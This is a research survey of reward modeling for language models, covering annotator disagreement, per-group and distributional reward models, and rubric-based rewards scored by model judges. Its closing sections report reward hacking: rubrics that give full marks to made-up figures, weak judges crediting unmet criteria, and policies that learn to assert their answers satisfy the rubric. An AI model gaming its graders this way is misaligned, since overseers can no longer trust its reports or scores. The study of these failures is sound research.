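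A stand-in can come much closer to the real value. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses during training, so psychiatrists don't have to label each one. The reward model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 18,569 question-and-answer pairs. It compares each response with a reference answer, gives two points for each of five clinical requirements the response meets, and adds or subtracts points for language and organization. But the method works for questions with known answers, which a conversation with a patient seldom has.

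Giving a poor stand-in a large weight can be worse than leaving the value out. If the best-of-16 illustration has an exact score for A and a stand-in for B whose correlation with true B is only 0.2, selecting on A alone gives gains of 1.77 in A and 0 in B. Equal weights on the standardized scores give 1.25 and 0.25, so the total falls to 1.50. A developer who cares much more about B than A might accept losing 0.52 of A to gain 0.25 of B.

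Economists have studied the same problem in human work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1991 result by Holmstrom and Milgrom showing that when an employer can't measure some parts of a job, it can do better by weakening the incentives for the parts it can measure. For example, paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving. The comparison is imperfect because a language model has no limited supply of effort to divide. But if answers that score higher on helpfulness tend to be more harmful, and the only harmlessness score comes from a toxicity classifier, a developer may do better to stop training on helpfulness early, even while true helpfulness is still improving.

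## Values on which people disagree

Earlier sections compared a reward model's scores with a single true value for each response. But two careful people can understand a joke about a politician equally well and still disagree about whether an assistant should tell it. A reward model trained on both people's choices can be reliable for only one of them.

Disagreement like this is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

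### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from carelessness or unclear instructions, and others from different beliefs about facts or different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) argues that developers need to know the cause because each calls for a different response. The table follows the paper's approach but treats disagreement about facts separately.

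| Cause | Example | Effect of collecting more labels | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator clicks the wrong button | Random mistakes average out | Quality checks |
| Unclear instructions | Some annotators rate the user's message instead of the reply | A more precise mixture of two different tasks | Clearer instructions |
| Different facts | Annotators disagree about whether a dose is safe | Common misconceptions remain | Sources or experts |
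| Different values | Annotators disagree about whether a joke is acceptable | A more precise measure of the split | A decision about whose view counts |

A reward model can't distinguish sincere disagreement from careless labeling by the choices alone. If 70% of labels favor one response, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.85 points. That split could mean that 30% of people sincerely prefer the other response, or that everyone prefers the first but annotators were so rushed that 60% of the labels are coin flips. The lead is the same in both cases, but only in the first does following it override almost a third of people.

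A developer can tell rushed labeling from a difference in values by showing people the same pair of responses twice. A rushed annotator will often contradict their earlier choice, while someone with different values usually won't. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. But learning it requires separate labels from each annotator, and the original releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 included only combined labels.

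Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were not about deep moral questions. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth in each dataset involved prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Refusals for safety reasons accounted for 16% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. These figures are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same examples independently.

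Ordinary reward models mostly fail to reflect such disagreements. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. This is partly because combining labels by majority vote makes a 3–1 split look unanimous. But even reward models trained on every individual label identified the divisive pairs no better than chance.

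### What one reward model learns from a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model learns when people's preferences differ. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

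Borda count of a response = average share of people who prefer it, over all the other responses

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair sampled equally often, and a model that can give any response any score.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician. Response A is a harsh joke, B is a mild one and C is a refusal. Sixty percent of annotators rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

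| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harsh joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: mild joke | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C: refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. With C's score set at zero, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. The model therefore predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B.

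B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. A comes first if the data leaves out C or if more than half of the comparisons are between A and B. A developer who adds refusals to the data to teach the model when to refuse could therefore reverse the model's ranking of the two jokes, even though nobody has changed their mind about them.

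Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If slightly more than a third of those who like A best claim to prefer the refusal to the mild joke, B's average drops below 60% and A comes first.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose including the information takes 1 point of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives 10 points to each of the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 points. If the 20% gained only 1 point each, there would be an average loss of 0.6 points. The comparisons would be identical in both cases, with 80% against including it.

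Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Asking people to rate how much a response helps them would provide some of the missing information, but a small group with extreme wishes could then outweigh everyone else, and people could exaggerate their ratings. A single reward model ranks responses by average benefit if people's views vary in the same way around each response's average. This assumption is reasonable when the variation comes from random mistakes, but not in the Pell Grant example.

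### Whose judgments majority labels discard

Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens when developers settle disagreements by majority vote. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labeled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and on 43% of those they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

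A language classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the posts where annotators had agreed, but only 58% of the posts where they had disagreed. Training on the proportions of votes instead made no significant difference. A version that predicted the labels of 106 annotators separately and then averaged the predictions matched only 55% of the majority labels on disputed posts.

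These figures are weaker evidence about minority views than they seem, because the test treats the majority label as correct even when the vote was 2–1. A model that represented the dissenting annotator well would score badly. More worryingly, the classifier trained on majority labels was overconfident. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the version that predicted each annotator's labels separately.

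Annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of the highlighted words were the same. These annotators seem to have noticed the same things and judged them differently, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the splits. The dataset has only three labels per post and no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so it can't show whether the outvoted annotators belonged to particular groups.

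Oesterling and colleagues had much richer data, the DICES dataset, which contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, whose age, gender, education and ethnicity are known. They trained a simple model to imitate each rater with readable rules, such as "unsafe if the reply accepts a false claim and changes the subject". To check that the method could detect real differences, they had GPT-4o play one annotator who considered weapons safe and another who considered drugs safe. The rules correctly identified how the two differed.

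The method revealed some simple misunderstandings that collecting more ratings would not have fixed. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover.

The researchers then compared the rules for each demographic group with those for the overall majority. For most groups, some rules identified replies that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. Training on majority labels would discard those judgments. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, white raters, college graduates and Gen Z, which were the largest groups in their categories.

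The comparison counted only replies that a group judged more harshly than the majority did, so it can't show whose views are lost when the majority is stricter. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes these differences. They suggest adding every group's rules to the majority's, so that the policy covers anything that any group considers harmful. This would protect more people, but it could make an assistant refuse far too often.

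### Measurements on reward models

Unlike these two studies, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers trained one reward model on everyone's choices while varying the relative size of the groups.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
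|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The model's accuracy in predicting the minority's preferences fell to about the level of guessing once the majority was twice the size of the minority. At 10 to 1, it was worse than guessing because the model applied the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite. Real groups probably agree more often than these two did, so the drop in accuracy would usually be smaller.

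Measurements with real people show differences between groups, but they are harder to interpret. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with 60 demographic groups on questions from US opinion surveys, converting the models' scores for the possible answers into percentages. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

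The conversion to percentages is a weak point, because closely spaced scores become nearly even percentages, which make a reward model seem closer to groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Most of the data also date from 2024. Describing the target group in the prompt rarely helped, and most reward models matched a group better without the description. Developers therefore can't count on a description to make a reward model represent a group.

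*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used people's ratings of actual chatbot responses from PRISM, an international dataset. The Tülu 3 reward model predicted preferences with an average accuracy of 63% across the seven countries studied, but accuracy was 69% for Canada and only 52% for Mexico. The gap could reflect a bias against Mexican preferences, but it could also reflect more disagreement or less consistent ratings among the Mexican participants. All the conversations were in English, so the results may not apply to Spanish speakers writing in Spanish. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored inconsistently across languages, possibly because of the languages that dominated their original training.

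### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each group. Their method doesn't need to know the groups in advance, only how many there are. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The policy then maximizes

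lowest average score given by any group's reward model − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

At each step, training tries to improve results for the group that is currently worst off. If the scores are accurate, this rule can't sacrifice a small group for a large enough gain to others, as a weighted sum can.

In tests with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 judged each trained policy's answers against the starting model's on behalf of two simulated groups. In one of the three populations tested, the max-min policy won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A policy trained with a single reward model won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were the same size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when one was ten times as large as the other. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because the max-min policy's reward models also learned from equal groups. The second group did better under max-min in all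 three populations, but these gains are uncertain because the tests used only 50 prompts.

The strongest objection to separate models is that they divide the data. If a developer has 20,000 comparisons and one group is ten times the size of the other, the smaller group's model gets about 1,800, slightly fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than guessing. The max-min rule makes this worse because it relies on the smaller group's model whenever that group appears worse off.

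A shared reward model can serve even the minority better than a separate one would. Suppose the shared model has a reliability of 0.8 for the majority's values, and the minority's values have a correlation of 0.7 with the majority's. If the model's errors are unrelated to either group's values, its reliability for the minority is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A separate model with a reliability of 0.5 would serve the minority worse. It would be better only if the correlation were below about 0.63.

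The worst-off group is also hard to identify, because the scores from separately trained reward models have no common zero point. The developer must decide how to compare the groups, and that decision affects which groups benefit. Even with a fair scale, a small group with very demanding preferences could hold back improvements for everyone else.

Starting every group's model from a general one reduces the data problem. When Oh and colleagues trained the OpenAssistant reward model further on each country's ratings, average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. The same approach raised Tülu 3 only from 62.6% to 62.9%. When they trained only on pairs where the country's annotators disagreed with the general model, accuracy fell to 47% for OpenAssistant and 39% for Tülu 3, probably because these pairs include many mistakes and train the model to reverse preferences that the country actually shares.

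Their own method gives less weight to the strongest disagreements, and its best versions reached 63.4% for OpenAssistant and 63.0% for Tülu 3. Giving strong disagreements less weight is sensible if they are usually mistakes, but it could also remove the preferences that most clearly distinguish a community from everyone else.

### Predicting a range of scores

Another approach keeps one reward model but has it predict how people's scores for a response would vary. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is

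Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Unlike the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, this spread doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the objective behind each comparison. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. For a model that predicted a range of scores, the rate was 32% using its average score, but only 13% using a score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers didn't train policies against these reward models, so the figures only describe how the models ranked given responses.

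Zhang and colleagues found that the version with a mean and standard deviation worked poorly on real disagreements between annotators, choosing the preferred response only 53% of the time on MultiPref. Adding information about ties and the strength of each preference raised its accuracy to 66%, the same as ordinary reward models. It still identified divisive pairs only modestly well, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

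The main objection is that knowing the spread of scores doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose 90% of people would give a frank answer 8 out of 10 and the rest would give it 1, while everyone would give a bland answer 5. Ranking answers by their average score favors the frank one, while ranking them by a score near the bottom of the range favors the bland one. Choosing the bland answer makes sense if the minority is objecting to dangerous advice, but not if they simply dislike bullet points, and the spread alone doesn't show which is the case.

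### Personal reward models

Many disagreements don't need a common answer. If one user likes short replies and another likes detailed ones, an assistant can give each what they want. Oh and colleagues describe two methods for learning such preferences. PAL represents each user as a mixture of several typical sets of preferences, and VPL summarizes a person's past choices in a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as input. PAL needs much less data than training a separate model for every user, because it only has to estimate the proportions of each user's mixture.

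Personal models suit the disagreements about length and format that were common in Zhang's datasets, but they are a poor way to settle questions that affect other people. Someone who wants help harassing a colleague shouldn't get it just because a reward model has learned their preferences accurately. A personal model could also learn that a user enjoys flattery or dislikes accurate news about their political party. A developer would therefore still need the same rules on honesty and harm for all users.

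The evidence for personal models is also limited. Oh and colleagues point out that researchers have tested them largely on artificial or image-based preferences and reported averages over users instead of results for each population. A good average could hide poor predictions for people whose preferences are unusual.

### Public deliberation over principles

A developer can ask a representative group of people to agree on common rules instead of inferring them from thousands of separate choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to represent the public picks the principles and a language model applies them to responses. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings and factual errors, which voting on pairs of responses can't. It also lets people give reasons and propose compromises.

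People often agree on a principle because it is vague. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that responses should encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. Almost everyone can accept this, but making it precise requires choosing between different views of equality. If the group leaves the principle vague, the model that applies it makes that choice instead. The group would therefore have to decide difficult cases as well as general principles, which takes much more time. The organizers also have to decide which public the group should represent, which is not obvious for an assistant used in a hundred countries.

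### What annotators are there to provide

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on why it asked people for their judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to review, provide evidence about a fact, or exercise authority to decide how the system should behave. The evidence can concern an independent fact, such as a safe dose, or what a community believes. The last column of the table gives the implications for reward models.

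| What annotators provide | Who should judge | What a split vote means | What a good reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Some annotators misapplied the standard | The developer's own choice |
| Evidence about an independent fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some annotators are mistaken | The fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | The share of people holding each view |
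| Authority to decide | A representative group whose decisions the developer accepts | People need a fair way to settle the conflict | The result of the agreed decision rule |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Its researchers said they were training the model to follow their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreement with their own labels. In a study from the same year, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, an approach Coyne classifies as evidence.

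These roles would lead to different reward models for the politician jokes. If annotators extend the judgment of a developer who wants mild humor, a good reward model always prefers B to A, although 60% of annotators chose A. If they provide evidence about the community, the model should predict a 60–40 split. Pairwise accuracy can't test that prediction well, because a model that is certain everyone prefers A and one that correctly predicts 60% both match 60% of individual choices, the highest possible accuracy on that pair. Calibration matters much more here than in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, which had a single true reward.

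Even with a perfectly calibrated reward model, training can turn a small majority preference into nearly all of the assistant's responses. A 60% preference for joke A corresponds to a reward lead of 0.41 points. If the starting model is equally likely to tell either joke, training with τ = 1 gives A 60% of their combined probability, but τ = 0.1 gives it 98%.

For factual questions, a majority is useful only if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of 25 annotators is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if a common misconception means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. In that case, a few experts are more useful than a large representative sample.

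Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne argues that annotators can have it only if they represent the population and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. Ordinary crowdworkers meet neither condition. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff can't honestly say that the public made the decision, and saying so could shift blame for harmful responses away from it. One argument for leaving some decisions to developers is that it keeps them clearly responsible for the results.

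Coyne recommends choosing the role of outside input separately for each quality. Developers could decide on tone themselves, consult experts about medical facts, survey a community about offensiveness, and give a representative group authority over politically controversial questions. This approach suits separate reward models, but it makes their scores even harder to add together, because a one-point difference in score might reflect expert agreement about a drug in one model and a divided public's view of a joke in another.

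Coyne points out that the same choice of roles applies to deciding how much each objective counts. If a representative group defines harmlessness but the developer alone sets its weight, the developer can still make the group's judgments almost irrelevant.

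## Written criteria and model judges in place of learned rewards

A reward model learns a value from people's choices, so nobody has to define the value. Alternatively, a team can write the value down and have a language model, called the judge, rate how well each response fits the description. A team with no preference comparisons about grief counseling can still list what a good reply to a bereaved person should do, and can quickly revise the list if it turns out to be wrong.

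The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Anthropic wrote a set of principles in plain English, and a model used them to criticize and revise its own responses and then to choose between pairs of responses. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but they were still used to train a conventional reward model. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, a model checked responses against narrow safety rules, such as that a refusal should not sound judgmental, and the results counted directly toward the reward.

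Both methods apply the same principles to every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) contrasts them with newer methods that write a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of explicit criteria that a judge can check one by one.

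Several developers have published work on rubrics since 2025. OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Scale AI described a method for training models with rubrics in 2025 and studied its failures in 2026. Huawei adapted rubrics to questions about images. DeepSeek-V4 uses a model that judges against written criteria instead of conventional reward models.

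### Scoring a reply to a grieving user

To train on a rubric, a person or a language model first writes criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight. The judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

GRPO or a similar algorithm trains the policy on this number just as it would on a reward model's score.

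Suppose a user writes that their father died three weeks ago, that everyone expects them to be back to normal, and that they feel worse than they did at the funeral. In four sentences, Response A mentions the father and the pressure from other people, explains that three weeks is very early, and invites the user to talk about him. Response B opens with a stock line of sympathy, explains that grief has no timetable, and gives ten numbered tips, including joining a bereavement group and when to see a doctor.

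*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the weights in the table for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to what this user said | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Avoids playing down the loss or hurrying the user | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that such feelings are normal after three weeks | 0.7 (important) | Yes | Yes |
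| Mentions when to seek professional help | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Suggests a source of support | 0.3 (optional) | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |

The responses tie, although many bereaved people would find A much kinder. If the judge accepts the stock line as a response to what the user said, B's reward rises to 1.00. If the developer makes professional help an essential criterion, B wins by 0.74 to 0.67, but if it becomes optional, A wins by 0.81 to 0.69. The rubric also has no criterion for length. Adding an important criterion that the reply be short enough for an exhausted person to read would put A ahead by 0.77 to 0.60.

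A rubric is a multi-objective reward with many small objectives. Like a sum of reward models, it can have unreliable scores, disputed weights and missing values.

A criterion's influence also still depends on how much its scores vary. If a share p of responses meets a criterion with weight w, the standard deviation of its contribution, before dividing by the total weight, is

w × √(p(1 − p))

An essential criterion that 98% of responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.14, so it influences training slightly less than an optional criterion that half of them meet, which has a standard deviation of 0.15. When every response meets every criterion, the rubric gives no signal. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a training run in which all eight responses earned full credit for 41.2% of prompts, so only other parts of the reward, such as length penalties, could distinguish them.

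### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal's group at Scale AI tested the method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt, and used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

They compared two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula took the weighted average, as in the example above. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. They also trained policies on three simpler rewards: a 1-to-10 rating with no rubric, a 1-to-10 rating with the reference answer in view, and a list of generic criteria that was the same for every prompt.

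The implicit version did best overall. Its relative gains over ratings that used neither a rubric nor a reference answer were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its gains over ratings with a reference answer were consistent but small. Generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones because they missed what each question required.

A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, which allowed a comparison with rubrics written by people.

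| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. A rubric written without one was hardly better than just showing the judge the reference. Rubrics generated with a reference did about as well as human-written ones.

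In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies, so some of the 31% gain could reflect what that judge tends to accept. Many tests of reward models share this weakness. GPQA-Diamond has known answers and gives more independent evidence, but the gain there was much smaller.

The implicit version also loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive. Developers can read the criteria but not the weights, because the judge combines the criteria in its own way. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune.

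### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Most rubric methods use existing language models to write and apply the criteria. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train models for both tasks on ordinary human comparisons. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two responses.

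The rubric writer and the judge first learn to imitate example rubrics and judgments. The judge then trains with GRPO while the writer is frozen, and it is rewarded when its choice matches the human label and when it addresses every criterion. Next, the writer trains while the judge is frozen. No one labels the rubrics themselves, so the writer earns a point when its rubric leads the judge to the human choice. The cycle then repeats on new data.

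Training the judge before the rubric writer matters because an unreliable judge's verdicts don't indicate which rubrics are good. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on a set of reward model tests, but 72.4% when the writer was trained first. The reversed order lowered accuracy on precise instruction following from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the full set, a comparable pair of models trained only to imitate examples averaged 70.1%, and Qwen3-8B, used in both roles without further training, averaged 58.9%.

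One test question is whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM began its rubric with a strict requirement to address thumb wars, and its judge chose the correct response. Two other judge models lost track of the question after reading a long introduction about armed conflict, and one of them chose a response about real wars.

The method also produced better policies. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.8 on tests of instruction following and general preference. It averaged 52.3 after GRPO with an earlier reasoning judge and 55.4 after GRPO with Rubric-ARM.

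However, training on comparisons brings back some of the problems that written criteria were supposed to avoid. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, a criterion such as "covers the topic thoroughly" will predict their choices, and the model that writes the criteria will be rewarded for it. Rubric-ARM is a learned reward model with a readable intermediate step. A developer can inspect that step and delete a bad criterion, which isn't possible with an ordinary score, but the criteria may not be the reasons for people's choices.

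Rubric-ARM compares responses in pairs. Scoring them one at a time, as GRPO usually requires, often produces ties like the one in the grief example. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion the judge rates 95% likely to be true contributes 0.9, and one rated 55% likely contributes 0.1. The method also trains the writer and judge in turns, and it penalizes long or repetitive rubrics.

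### Generated rubrics against human ones

Human and generated rubrics gave similar results in Scale AI's experiment, but this depended on good reference answers. Most open-ended requests have no such answer, so a model has to work out from the prompt alone what a good response requires. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this, using 1,147 pairs of responses. Annotators wrote a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. The table shows how often judges chose the better response.

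| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, and stronger models did not clearly narrow the gap. Having a model write more rubrics or revise them repeatedly didn't help either. The absolute scores are lower than they would be on ordinary pairs because the researchers picked difficult ones. In many, the worse response was much longer or sounded more confident, which is how a judge could do worse than guessing. But each row uses the same pairs, so the gap between the last two columns is good evidence that the models wrote poor criteria.

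Depending on the method, generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of these extra criteria may have been reasonable, but others were clearly harmful. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that made up a rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked.

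The gap was largest for safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25% of safety pairs when it used rubrics it had written itself with the best-performing method, compared with 91% when it used human rubrics, which spelled out when to refuse. The benchmark has only about 80 safety pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The result is also worrying because safety is one of the areas where developers have used written rules the longest.

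Even with human-written rubrics, no judge scored much above 85%. In one case, the judge flagged that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but still chose it because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues found that judges often trade requirements off against other merits. This is a risk for any method that lets the judge combine the criteria.

### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

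Questions with no honest answer of the kind requested are especially hard for generated rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 such questions. Each comes with a small amount of evidence that can't support the conclusion the question demands, and a list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence without seeing this list. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if Opus's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and makes claims the list doesn't allow.

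One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model nevertheless wrote a rubric in which one criterion gave full marks for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of working. The dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

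Across eleven rubric writers and 150 questions, the failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on those 45, so the method can work if the criteria are right. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the hard questions from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers didn't measure whether the revised rubrics also rewarded unnecessary refusals.

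The exact rates are not very reliable. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores the same, and the failure rate was 33%, 76% or 67% depending on which model checked for dishonest claims. The test also lets the attacker read the rubric. A policy in training normally sees only the rewards, so it might take a long time to find the same weakness. But if a rubric gives a made-up number 100 points and an honest answer 36, training will reinforce the made-up number whenever the policy produces one.

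### Judges that give credit too easily

A good rubric can still produce bad rewards if the judge misapplies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how these errors change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Some judges are far worse, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly gave credit in 37% of its medical judgments.

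Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit were judged unmet by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. These figures are conservative because a single panel member's vote was enough to count the credit as deserved.

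HealthBench scores showed the same difference. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also the one Scale AI used in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The gains in that paper could still be real, but they might have been larger or lasted longer with a better judge.

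The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required point. In the grief example, a judge that accepted a stock line of sympathy as a response to the user's own words would be making the third kind of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so the stronger judge mostly made the same kinds of errors less often.

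Self-praise in a response can also raise the score a judge gives it. *OPD Before RL* describes policies that learned to claim that their answers were correct or satisfied the rubric. Scores fell when a judge regraded such answers under instructions to ignore these claims and quote supporting text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats susceptibility to such claims as one of several judge biases that a policy can exploit, along with a preference for long or flattering answers.

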